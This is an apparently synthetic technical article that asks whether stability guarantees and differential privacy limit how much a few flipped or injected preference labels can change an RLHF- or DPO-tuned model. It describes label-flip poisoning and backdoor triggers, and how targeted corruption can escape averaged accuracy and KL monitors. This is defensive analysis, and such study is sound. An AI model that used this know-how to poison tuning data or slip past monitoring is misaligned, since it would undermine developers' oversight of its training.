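# Do stability guarantees limit how much a few corrupted preference labels can shift a tuned model?

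## Preference labels, how they tune a model, and what counts as a shift

Preference tuning is the stage of training that adjusts a language model towards answers people judge better. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then labels one answer as preferable. Developers tune the model on many thousands of these labels, which also affect its answers to prompts no annotator saw. Some labels will be wrong because annotators tire, disagree or misread, and someone can also deliberately label the worse answer as preferable. A stability guarantee is a mathematical result that limits how much the output of a training procedure can change when a small part of its data changes. Whether such guarantees limit the harm from a few corrupted labels depends on how labels change the model and which change is measured.

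### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference label is a record of which of two answers an annotator preferred. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair. The label is only comparative. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, just better than the other one.

Honest labels are already noisy. For InstructGPT, an early and influential set of tuned models from OpenAI, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one dishonest ranking could corrupt 36 labels. In many current datasets, Lambert notes, a strong language model judges the answers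 instead, so anyone who can influence that model can influence the labels.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the labels in two stages. The first fits a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer returns a single number r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking players by their match results, connects these numbers to the labels. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b at

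P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. Training then looks for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising the average over all pairs of the logistic loss

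−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where a is the answer that the label marks as better. The loss is close to zero when the reward model agrees with the label by a wide margin, and it grows roughly in proportion to the margin when the two disagree. A label flip swaps a and b and leaves the text alone, so a pair that used to widen the gap between the two rewards now narrows it.

### Tuning with a KL penalty, and DPO

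The second stage tunes the language model itself, which the mathematical literature calls the policy and writes π(y|x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. Tuning maximises the average over prompts of

(expected reward of the policy's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, the model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over answers of π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π gives high probability to answers that π₀ made very improbable. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data.

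This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, tuning multiplies the odds between two answers by e raised to their reward difference over β. When β is small, a modest error in the reward becomes a large change in what the model writes.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

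−log σ(β log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)]).

DPO tunes the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, each measured against the reference policy. RLHF and DPO share an optimum in theory, but they can produce different policies in practice because RLHF scores newly generated answers during tuning, while standard DPO uses only the pairs in the dataset. The DPO loss also constrains only the gap within each pair. Lambert describes training in which the probabilities of both answers fall, the rejected one faster, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset.

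### Who corrupts the data

The most constrained attacker can only flip labels. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, model this attacker as a malicious annotator who cannot change the prompts or answers, and they consider this arguably the most realistic case. An attacker who injects pairs has more freedom because they also write the text. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, stress that a label flipper, by contrast, is limited to the comparisons already in the dataset.

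In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a chosen word or phrase, called a trigger, in some training prompts and makes the labels on those prompts favour the unwanted answer, so that the tuned model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *GREAT* (2025) studies backdoors that also respond to triggers absent from the poisoned data.

These types overlap, as *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes of poisoning in general. A typical preference backdoor edits the prompt and reverses the label, which makes it an injected pair, so a theorem about label flips does not cover it. A theorem about replacing whole training examples covers both flips and injected pairs, but its bound is usually looser.

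Much of the work on making offline RLHF robust assumes that label errors are random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies this limitation and proposes DPO methods for the case where an adversary chooses which labels to flip, up to a fixed number.

### Ten flips on two prompts

A small example shows why the placement of corrupted labels matters. Suppose the reward model has one free parameter for each prompt, the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B. If annotators preferred A in p comparisons and B in q, the logistic loss is lowest when the sigmoid of that difference equals A's share of the labels, p/(p + q), so the fitted difference is ln(p/q).

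| Comparisons on the prompt | Split | Fitted difference | Split after ten flips | Fitted difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 to 400 | 0.405 | 590 to 410 | 0.364 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | +1.10 | 5 to 15 | −1.10 |

Ten flips barely change the preference on the first prompt but reverse it on the second. Tuning enlarges this contrast. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β is 0.1. The flips then lower the tuned model's probability of A from 98.3% to 97.4% on the first prompt and from 99.998% to 0.002% on the second.

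If both prompts belong to one dataset of 1,020 comparisons, the poisoning rate is about 1% in either case. The effects differ because the loss curves more sharply around its minimum for the first prompt. The curvature is the prompt's number of comparisons times A's share times B's share, which comes to 240 for the first prompt and 3.75 for the second. A single flip moves the minimum by roughly one over the curvature, or 0.004 for the first prompt and 0.27 for the second. The number of labels bearing on a prompt therefore matters as well as the size of the dataset. Ten flips scattered at random over the 1,020 comparisons would put only 0.2 of a flip on the small prompt on average, whereas an adversary would put all ten there.

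If all 20 labels favour A, the loss has no finite minimum and the fitted difference grows without bound, but flipping one label brings it down to ln 19, or about 2.94. So without a further constraint on the reward, no finite cap on the shift can hold for every dataset. With many labels, a few flips barely move the fitted difference, but they can still reverse a narrow lead. If 1,000 comparisons for a prompt split 501 to 499, two flips reverse the lead while moving the fitted difference by less than 0.01.

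Real reward models share parameters between prompts, so a label on one prompt also affects how the model scores answers to similar prompts. As a result, more honest labels usually bear on a prompt than are attached to it. A rare topic still resembles the prompt with 20 comparisons, because few honest labels bear on it. A trigger phrase that no honest annotator saw is more vulnerable, because the honest labels include no examples of how to treat it.

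A real Bradley-Terry fit can be just as fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models from users' votes between pairs of answers. Deleting 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model. Both votes recorded losses by one of the two leading models to much weaker ones, ranked 43rd and 45th, and deleting them moved that model into first place. It had played more matches than any other model, so scarce data does not explain the change. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert annotators, changing the top-ranked model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes, so the dataset seventeen times larger was far more fragile. These results come from deleting votes in a leaderboard, not flipping labels in a tuning set, but the loss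 function is the same.

### Four measures of shift

Theorems usually bound the distance between the parameters of a model trained on clean data and those of the same model trained on corrupted data. Users are affected by the model's behaviour, so this bound has to be converted into one on behaviour. This is possible for a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features up to normalisation. Yang and colleagues use an earlier lemma showing that two such policies are within ε of each other if their parameters are within ε/(2√m), where m is the number of features. With 4,096 features, the lemma requires the parameters to be 128 times closer than the policies. There is no comparably simple rule for a network that also learns its features. Two reward functions can also be far apart and still produce exactly the same policy, if they differ only by a constant for each prompt.

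KL divergence between the two tuned policies is a more direct measure of behaviour, but it is normally averaged over prompts. A trigger that appears in one prompt in 100,000 might raise the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 99.9%. The divergence would be about 6.9 on a triggered prompt but only 0.00007 averaged over all prompts, which is too small for any monitor to detect.

Rare answers raise a similar problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The construction gives answers with reward above some level t a total probability of about c/t. This raises the average reward by about c however large t is, while the divergence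 approaches zero as t grows. With light tails, a small divergence does force a small change in average reward. The open reward models tested in the paper appeared light-tailed, so for them the danger from rare answers was mostly theoretical, but the calculation about rare prompts does not depend on the tails.

Average loss or accuracy is the easiest measure to obtain, because developers already compute it on held-out pairs, but it is a weak guide to the policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a low enough expected error in the reward model guarantees a good policy, but that any fixed level of error allows a bad one. This is mainly because tuning moves the policy towards answers unlike those used to measure the error. They found similar problems under the kind of regularisation that RLHF uses.

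Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, flipped preference labels only on pairs that touched on hate speech. Reversing a quarter of those labels lowered the accuracy of a small reward model built on GPT-2 from 66.7% to 65.6%, and reversing all of them lowered it only to 63.4%. A developer who watched only that figure could easily mistake the smaller drop for ordinary variation between training runs.

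Small changes in predicted probability can also correspond to large changes in reward. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied three answers under the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators prefer the second answer to the third 98% of the time, the paper's formula implies that raising the first answer's chance of beating the third from 98% to 99.99% raises its chance of beating the second from 50% to over 99%.

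The victim of a targeted attack cares about behaviour on rare or triggered prompts, which is the hardest of the four to cap. The defender does not know which prompts to test, so a useful cap has to hold for every prompt separately. Such a cap would also limit the average shift, but limiting only the average could still allow a large shift on a single prompt.

### The form of a guarantee

Whatever the measure, a guarantee has the same form: if datasets D and D′ differ in at most k labels and T is the training procedure, then the distance between T(D) and T(D′) is at most f(k). The function f usually depends on other things, such as the size of the dataset and the strength of any penalty on large parameters. Some guarantees hold for all datasets and others only for the dataset in hand, which can matter a great deal. For example, the prompt split 600 to 400 moves little under ten flips, even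 though the unanimous prompt rules out any finite bound across all datasets. A bound can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. A proof that the probability of a harmful answer rises by at most 1.3 is vacuous because no probability can rise by more than 1.

Several lines of research help determine how large f is. Uniform stability analysis uses the way the model is trained to cap the change in loss over all datasets and test inputs. Differential privacy gets its cap from random noise that the developer adds during training. More recent theorems count the label flips an attacker needs to reach a chosen target policy. Influence functions estimate which labels matter most to a particular model, but they do not provide a cap. Poisoning experiments corrupt actual preference data and measure the resulting shift. The measured shift is a lower bound on f, because no valid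 cap can be smaller than a shift already produced under the same conditions.

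## Uniform stability: a cap that follows from how the model is trained

Uniform stability limits how much one training example can change the trained model's loss, so it also limits what a dishonest annotator can do. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff defined it in 2002 to learn when a model's loss on its training data is a fair guide to its loss on new data, not to study attackers. If no single example has much effect on the trained model, the model cannot be memorising its data example by example, and the two losses must be close. Earlier stability arguments gave weaker guarantees than rival methods, which showed that the error is small with high probability. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) credits Bousquet and Elisseeff with first addressing that gap.

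Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use a version that covers randomised training. A training procedure T is ε-uniformly stable if, for every two datasets D and D′ of n examples that differ in at most one example, and for every test example z,

E[loss of T(D) on z − loss of T(D′) on z] ≤ ε.

The expectation E averages only over the procedure's randomness, such as the order in which it visits the examples. ε has to cover the worst choice of the datasets and the test example. In preference tuning, an example is a preference pair, so replacing one covers both a flipped label and an injected pair. Some definitions, such as the one in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), remove an example instead of replacing it. Replacing a pair amounts to removing it and adding another, so a cap of ε on removals gives a cap of 2ε on replacements.

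### Many changes and unusual inputs

If an attacker changes k pairs, the loss on z moves by at most kε, since the changes can be made one at a time and each moves the loss by at most ε. The ε bound still applies after the first change because the definition covers every dataset, including corrupt ones.

Each preference pair is a single record, so k is the number of corrupted pairs. One dishonest act can corrupt several. If a dishonest InstructGPT ranking corrupts 36 pairs, the cap is 36ε. Counting is harder in the older field of pairwise learning, where the procedure builds pairs from single examples and one changed example can affect many pairs. *Simple Stochastic and Online Gradient Descent Algorithms for Pairwise Learning* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2021) proves stability bounds for that case.

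The definition covers every possible z, even one unlike the training data, such as a prompt containing a trigger that no honest annotator ever saw. If a backdoor raises a reward model's probability of preferring a harmful answer from 0.1% to 99.9% on one triggered prompt, the loss on that pair changes by ln 999, or about 6.9. Any cap kε below 6.9 rules this out, however rare the trigger is. If the training procedure is randomised, the cap limits the average over training runs, so a single run can exceed it.

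A cap on how much the loss can change also limits how much the margin can change. The margin is the quantity inside σ in the logistic loss, and for a reward model it is the difference between two answers' rewards. The margin of answer a over answer b equals the loss when the label favours b minus the loss when it favours a. A uniform cap covers both labels, so if neither loss changes by more than c, the margin changes by at most 2c. This holds for any two answers to any prompt.

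*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls uniform stability "deliberately stringent" and warns that it can be too strong a condition for large non-convex models, which is why many theorists now work with weaker versions. One of these, on-average stability, requires only that the loss change little on average when one example is replaced by an uncorrupted draw from the data distribution. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) proves that uniform stability implies on-average stability.

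The reverse does not hold. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one honest pair in a million, and adding one such pair to the data changes the loss on triggered prompts by 5. About two in a million random replacements add or remove such a pair, so the trigger contributes at most 0.00001 to the average. A procedure can therefore meet a tight average bound even though an attacker who writes that one pair causes the full change of 5. The argument that extends a bound from one change to k changes also fails for an average bound, because after the first corrupt pair the data no longer come from the honest distribution.

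### The cap for a log-linear policy

For one kind of model the cap takes only a few lines to derive. Take a log-linear policy with parameters θ and log-probabilities θ·ψ(x, y) up to normalisation, where the feature vector ψ(x, y) has length at most 1. Let training minimise

F(θ) = (average DPO loss over the n pairs) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ holds the parameters of the reference policy and λ sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* analyses this objective with an added defence that removes or downweights some pairs. The plain objective already has a cap.

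The gradient is the vector that determines which way training moves θ. For a pair with preferred answer a, rejected answer b and margin m, let v = ψ(x, a) − ψ(x, b). The gradient of the DPO loss on that pair is −β(1 − σ(m))v. Flipping the label changes it to βσ(m)v, a difference of βv for any θ. Since v has length at most 2, one flip changes the pair's gradient by at most 2β and the gradient of the averaged loss by at most 2β/n. With k flips, the gradient of the averaged loss changes by at most 2βk/n.

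The penalty then limits how far this push can carry the minimum. It makes F strongly convex: between any two points, the gradient of F changes by at least λ times the distance between them. At the minimum for the clean data, θ*, the clean gradient is zero, so the corrupted gradient has length at most 2βk/n. At the minimum for the corrupted data, θ′, the corrupted gradient is zero. The corrupted gradient therefore changes by at most 2βk/n between the two points, which gives

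‖θ′ − θ*‖ ≤ 2βk/(λn).

An injected pair can shift the model up to twice as far as a flipped one. It replaces one gradient of length at most 2β with another that may point the opposite way, so the numerator becomes 4βk. The formula for flips also holds if gradient descent stops early, provided both runs start from the same point and the step size α is small enough. Each step shrinks the existing gap between the clean and corrupted runs by a factor of 1 − αλ and adds at most α · 2βk/n, so the gap never exceeds the same limit.

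A change in the parameters matters only through its effect on the policy. For features of length at most 1, the KL divergence between two log-linear policies is at most half the squared distance between their parameters, because the second derivative of the divergence is the covariance of the features, which cannot exceed 1 in any direction. This bound holds at each prompt separately, so it limits the change on a prompt that contains a trigger, not just the average change over prompts. The log-probability of any single answer moves by at most twice the parameter distance, because the answer's score and the log of the normalising sum can each move by at most that distance.

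With 100,000 pairs and β = 0.1, the formulas give these caps:

| λ | Label flips | Parameters move by at most | KL divergence at most | An answer's probability grows by a factor of at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 55 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 10 | 50 | 490 million |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

For 100 flips at λ = 0.001, the cap guarantees that a harmful answer the clean policy gives 0.1% of the time will not rise above 0.15% on any prompt, with or without a trigger. At 1,000 flips, the same answer could reach 5.5%. That bound is weak, but it still rules out a backdoor that works every time.

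The caps for 5,000 flips, and for 100 flips under the weaker penalty, are vacuous in practice. Both allow an answer with a probability of one in 400 million to become almost certain. The average loss at the reference policy is ln 2, so with λ = 0.001 the penalty alone lets the minimum lie up to about 37 away from θ₀. A parameter cap of 10 is tighter than that, but it excludes no change in behaviour that a user would care about.

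### What the penalty costs

A small example suggests that a loose proof only partly explains the large numbers. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 pairs contain a particular phrase, and the features of their answers overlap with those of no other pair. Each of these prompts has two possible answers, A and B, whose feature vectors have length 1 and point in opposite directions. The reference policy gives A and B equal probability. All 100 honest labels favour A, and the attacker flips all of them.

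| λ | Probability of A, honest labels | Probability of A, flipped labels | Parameters move by | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 54.9% | 45.1% | 0.198 | 0.2 |
| 0.00001 | 99.997% | 0.003% | 10.4 | 20 |

Under the strong penalty, the attack comes within about 1% of the cap, so no formula of this kind could give a much lower cap in that case. Under the weak penalty, the cap is about twice the actual movement, and it is too large to rule out the complete reversal of the policy that the attack causes.

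The strong penalty protects the model by reducing the influence of every label, including honest ones. A hundred unanimous honest labels move the policy only from 50% to 55%. A developer who wants 100 labels to be enough to teach the model something about a rare topic has to accept that 100 flipped labels can teach it the opposite. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* shows that the penalty also adds an error of up to λR to the gradient, where R is the radius of the region in which training stays.

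Plentiful honest data add curvature of their own, as they did for the prompt with 1,000 comparisons, and the true shift is then far below the cap. The uniform cap does not account for this extra curvature because it has to hold for every dataset, including one with no honest pairs on the topic under attack.

### From the reward model to the policy

In RLHF the labels affect the policy through the reward model, so the cap on changes to the reward model has to be extended to the policy. Let τ be the weight on the KL penalty in policy training (written β in the RLHF objective, but renamed here to distinguish it from the DPO setting above). If corruption changes every reward by at most Δ, the exponent in e^(r(x, y)/τ) in the formula for the optimal policy changes by at most Δ/τ. The normalising term log Z(x) also changes by at most Δ/τ, because it is the logarithm of a weighted average of those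 exponentials. Each log-probability therefore changes by at most 2Δ/τ.

If τ is 0.1 and rewards move by at most 0.01, no answer's probability changes by more than a factor of 1.22. If rewards move by up to 0.5, the limit is a factor of about 22,000. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a lemma showing that the absolute changes in probability, summed over all answers, are at most the gap between the largest and smallest changes in log-probability. When rewards move by at most 0.01, the total probability of any set of answers, such as all the harmful ones, therefore changes by at most ten percentage points.

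The same penalty strength λ gives a much weaker guarantee for a reward model than for DPO, because a DPO parameter measures log-probability directly, while a reward parameter is later divided by τ. For a linear reward model with features of length at most 1, flipping k = 100 of n = 100,000 pairs can move the parameters by up to 2k/(λn), which is 2 when λ is 0.001. With τ = 0.1, the resulting cap on the log-probability shift is 40, which is too large to be useful. The cap for DPO was 0.4 at the same λ, and the reward model needs a λ of 0.1 to match it.

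*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies training with no such penalty. The optimal policy then takes the answer with the highest reward, and if two answers nearly tie, a tiny change in reward can make the policy jump from one to the other. The best attainable reward barely changes, so a developer who watches the reward would see nothing unusual. Xu proves that a bonus for spreading probability across answers (entropy regularisation) makes the change in policy proportional to the change in reward again, but also makes the policy's behaviour more random. The bound 2Δ/τ likewise grows without limit as τ approaches zero.

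The limit Δ must cover answers that appear nowhere in the training data, because tuning can move the policy towards them. Suppose corruption raises the reward of one unseen answer by 2 but leaves the reward of every answer in the dataset unchanged, so the average error over the dataset is zero. If the reference policy gives the unseen answer a probability of 0.1%, and its reward would otherwise equal that of the alternatives, tuning with τ = 0.1 multiplies its odds by e²⁰ and makes it almost certain.

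Uniform stability passes this test because it covers every test pair. If the reward model's loss changes by at most c on every pair, every reward difference changes by at most 2c and every log-probability by at most 2c/τ. Most statistical guarantees for preference tuning do not pass. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), for instance, bounds the squared error in reward differences after weighting each answer by how often it appears in the data, so an answer that never appears has zero weight. More generally, Fluri and colleagues show that a reward model with low average error can still yield a bad policy.

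The bound 2Δ/τ also assumes that tuning reaches the exact optimum. Real tuning stops well before that, and two runs with nearly identical rewards could still diverge during training.

### What fails for deep networks

The derivation for log-linear policies relied on strong convexity, but the loss of a deep network is not even convex. It has many minima, and a small change in the data can send training to a different one. Hardt and colleagues analyze how much the lack of convexity weakens the stability guarantee. They follow stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters from one randomly chosen example at a time, on two datasets that differ in a single example. Each step has probability 1/n of using the differing example, which can add up to 2αL to the gap between the two runs' parameters, where α is the step size and L is the maximum gradient length. All other steps use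 an example that both datasets share, and the result depends on how these steps change the gap.

| Shape of the loss | Effect of a shared step on the gap | Cap on one change after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, with constant γ | Shrinks it | 2L²/(γn) |
| Convex | Never widens it | (2L²/n) × the sum of the step sizes |
| Non-convex | Can widen it | About T^(1 − 1/(sc + 1))/n |

The last cap assumes step sizes of at most c/t at step t, and a loss between 0 and 1. The smoothness constant s limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. A shared step can multiply the gap by 1 + αs, so small differences compound. The cap is still finite because SGD usually takes many steps before it reaches the differing example, and by then the step sizes have shrunk. When sc equals 1, one pass through the data gives a cap of about 1/√n, and ten passes raise it by a factor of about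 three. With strong convexity, extra training does not raise the cap.

Some ordinary training techniques help. Clipping long gradients enforces a value of L, and Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, reduces the effective s by the decay rate. But shared steps shrink the gap only once the decay rate exceeds s, and a decay that strong would outweigh the steepest curvature in the loss. Developers also tend to train language models with adaptive optimisers and step-size schedules that fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

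Another problem is that a network's features change during training. In a log-linear policy the map ψ is fixed, so a label can change how much weight the model puts on a feature but not which prompts have similar features. In a network, corrupt pairs that share a trigger can strengthen the trigger's representation, so that each further pair has a larger effect. The gradient shift from a flip is then no longer the constant vector βv, and the features can exceed length 1 unless the developer normalises them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* leaves guarantees beyond log-linear policies to future work.

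The simple cap does apply in one practical case, where a developer freezes a language model, normalises its final features and trains only a linear layer on them to output the reward. That reward model satisfies every assumption of the derivation. But the developer gives up whatever accuracy would have come from training the rest of the network, and the policy tuned with the reward model is still a deep network.

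### One over n, or one over the square root of n

For a log-linear policy with a fixed λ, the effect of one change falls as 1/n, so a given share of flipped labels has the same cap at any dataset size. But λ rarely stays fixed, because theory usually recommends weakening the penalty as data accumulate. A constant penalty would keep the model from learning what the larger dataset supports. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives the stability of convex learning with a strongly convex penalty as 1/√n, and the formula above gives the same rate if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

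Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, argue that 1/√n is also the best rate one can justify in general for a deep network trained by SGD on preference pairs. They study preference games, in which two policies compete to write the answer that a preference model favours, and each policy's objective includes the risk of a bad outcome as well as the average result. They call the 1/n rate "unrealistic" in this setting because it applies to models fitted with a strongly convex penalty.

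This argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured the rate. The rate may even be optimistic, because the non-convex cap of Hardt and colleagues gives 1/√n after one pass only if sc is at most 1. If sc is 9, it gives n^(−0.1), which for 100,000 pairs is about 0.3 per change, so the cap for four changes would cover the whole range of a loss between 0 and 1.

Even a 1/√n rate gives weak protection against an attacker. If every constant is one and the dataset has 100,000 pairs, changing one pair can move the loss by up to 1/316, so the cap stops limiting the shift after 316 changes, or 0.3% of the data. With a million pairs, it takes 1,000 changes, but that is only 0.1% of the data. A larger dataset therefore weakens the guarantee against an attacker who controls a fixed fraction of the annotators. At a 1/n rate with the same constants, the cap would stop limiting the shift only once the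 attacker had changed every pair.

The cap stops protecting the policy's behaviour after far fewer label changes than it takes to stop protecting the loss. With τ = 0.1, a log-probability can move by 2c/τ, or twenty times the cap on the loss. About 11 changes in 100,000 are then enough for the cap to allow some answer's probability to double. A bound of 1/√n works well for Bousquet and Elisseeff's purpose, because it puts the training loss of a model fitted to 100,000 pairs within about 0.003 of its expected loss on new pairs. But an attacker who changes k labels multiplies that figure by k, and the second stage of RLHF multiplies it again.

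Horwitz and colleagues explain that the KL penalty on the policy cannot make up for an unstable preference model. The penalty controls how strongly the policy responds to a given preference model, but how the preference model responds to its data depends only on how the developer fitted it. The two effects multiply. Their policy-level bound also contains the square root of the number of possible answers. For answers of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that factor is about 10¹¹⁷, so the bound is vacuous for language models at any dataset size, though it may be useful when there are only a few possible answers.

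### Recent theory and measurement for preference tuning

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply uniform stability to the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, with linear rewards, and obtain a rate of about 1/√n. Their dataset is a list of prompts, and they assume that training has access to the true reward of every answer. Replacing an example therefore changes the prompt, but training still uses the true rewards of the new prompt's answers. The theorem does not involve preference labels, so it does not bound the effect of corrupting them.

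In Li and colleagues' analysis, the stability of the procedure surprisingly improves with more training steps, unlike in the non-convex bound for SGD, because a policy with a small gradient in this setting must be close to optimal on the training objective. The improvement is slow. Bringing the policy's shortfall in reward down to the 1/√n rate takes about n² steps of gradient ascent on the full dataset, or about n⁴ steps of the stochastic version. For 100,000 prompts, that is 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ steps. In simulations with 24 and 32 feature dimensions, the shortfall followed the predicted rate. Li and colleagues also warn that a stable procedure will carry any bias in its data through to the policy. Stability limits how far the model can be from the one that uncorrupted labels would have produced, but that model may also be flawed.

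*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) drops the linear assumption and treats the reward as learned from preference data, with accuracy that changes as the policy changes, which is closer to practice. It studies how well the tuned policy generalises when the reward model scores answers unlike its training data, which is a different problem from an adversary choosing some of the labels.

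*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, October 2026) separates three sources of error in DPO: preferences that no reward function can represent, a model too small to represent the right one, and too little data. Neither more data nor a larger network removes the first, which arises when, for example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For the question of corrupted labels, the paper's useful result is a bound on accuracy in terms of loss. If the average logistic loss exceeds the best possible value by g, the model's accuracy on preference pairs is at most √(2g) below the best possible.

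Combined with a stability cap, this limits how much accuracy the model can lose. If corruption raises the average loss of an otherwise optimal model by 0.02, its accuracy falls by at most 20 percentage points; if the rise is 0.0002, accuracy falls by at most two. But loss and accuracy are both averages over the data distribution, so a rare trigger hardly affects them. Wills and colleagues count a pair as correct if tuning raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's, even if both probabilities fell.

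Guarantees also exist for deep reward models, but they are weak. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of choosing answers by a learned reward, meaning the true reward lost on average over prompts. The part of the bound that depends on the network falls as N^(−b/(d + 2b)), where N is the number of comparisons, d is the dimension of the input and b measures the smoothness of the true reward. With d = 384, the size of a small sentence embedding, and b = 2, going from one comparison to 100,000 reduces this term by only 6%. The bound is therefore of little use even for clean data, and it does not cover deliberately corrupted labels because it assumes that the comparisons are honest random draws.

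No experiment can measure uniform stability, since it is a maximum over all possible datasets. Retraining on altered data gives a lower bound, and one recent experiment can be compared directly with the formula for log-linear policies. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* reports a run with 160,000 training pairs, β = 1 and λ = 0.001 in which a targeted attack flipped 30% of the labels. The resulting policy's KL divergence from one trained on clean labels without the penalty was about 0.13. For the same settings, the formula allows the parameters to move by hundreds and gives a KL cap above 40,000. The experiment meets every assumption about the policy, so deep networks do not explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because many honest pairs bear on the same features, which the uniform cap ignores. The experiment does not show how much of the rest a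 better attack could close.

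## Differential privacy: a cap that follows from added noise

Differential privacy limits each record's influence by adding randomness to training. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to protect the people whose records an organisation analyses. If a result would be almost as likely without someone's record, it reveals little about that person. For the same reason, someone who submits a false record can do little to change the result.

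A training procedure T is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

P(T(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(T(D′) is in S).

The weaker form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. Here ε is the privacy level, not a stability cap, and smaller values mean more protection. One record can raise an outcome's probability by about 11% at ε = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1 and by a factor of about 3,000 at ε = 8.

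The set S can be any property of the trained model, such as preferring a harmful answer on one particular prompt, so the definition covers rare triggers as well as average behaviour. By the post-processing property, the guarantee also extends to anything a developer does with the model without using the private data again. A policy tuned against a private reward model therefore has the same ε as the reward model, whatever the tuning method. A uniform stability cap, by contrast, grew by a factor of 2/τ when it was extended from the reward model to the policy, and became very weak for deep networks. Differential privacy avoids both problems but requires adding noise during training.

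Like a stability cap on randomised training, the guarantee limits how much corruption can change the probability of getting a bad model across training runs, but it doesn't limit what any single run produces.

### From one change to many

Suppose an attacker changes k records one at a time. Each change multiplies an outcome's probability by at most e^ε, so all k together multiply it by at most e^(kε). They also cannot reduce it below e^(−kε) times its original value. This is called the group property.

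If ε = 1 and an outcome has a 1% probability on clean data, four changes can raise that probability to at most 55%. With five changes the multiplier is 148, so the formula no longer gives a cap below 100%. Applying the guarantee to the opposite outcome shows that the attack must still fail at least 0.7% of the time, which is too little to protect anyone.

The cap is most useful for rare outcomes because it multiplies the clean probability. If a harmful answer has a clean probability of 0.1%, one change at ε = 0.1 can raise it only to about 0.11%. A stability cap of 0.1 is additive, so it would allow 10.1%. The weakness of the multiplicative cap is that the multiplier grows exponentially in k. It stays close to one while k is well below 1/ε, then rises very fast.

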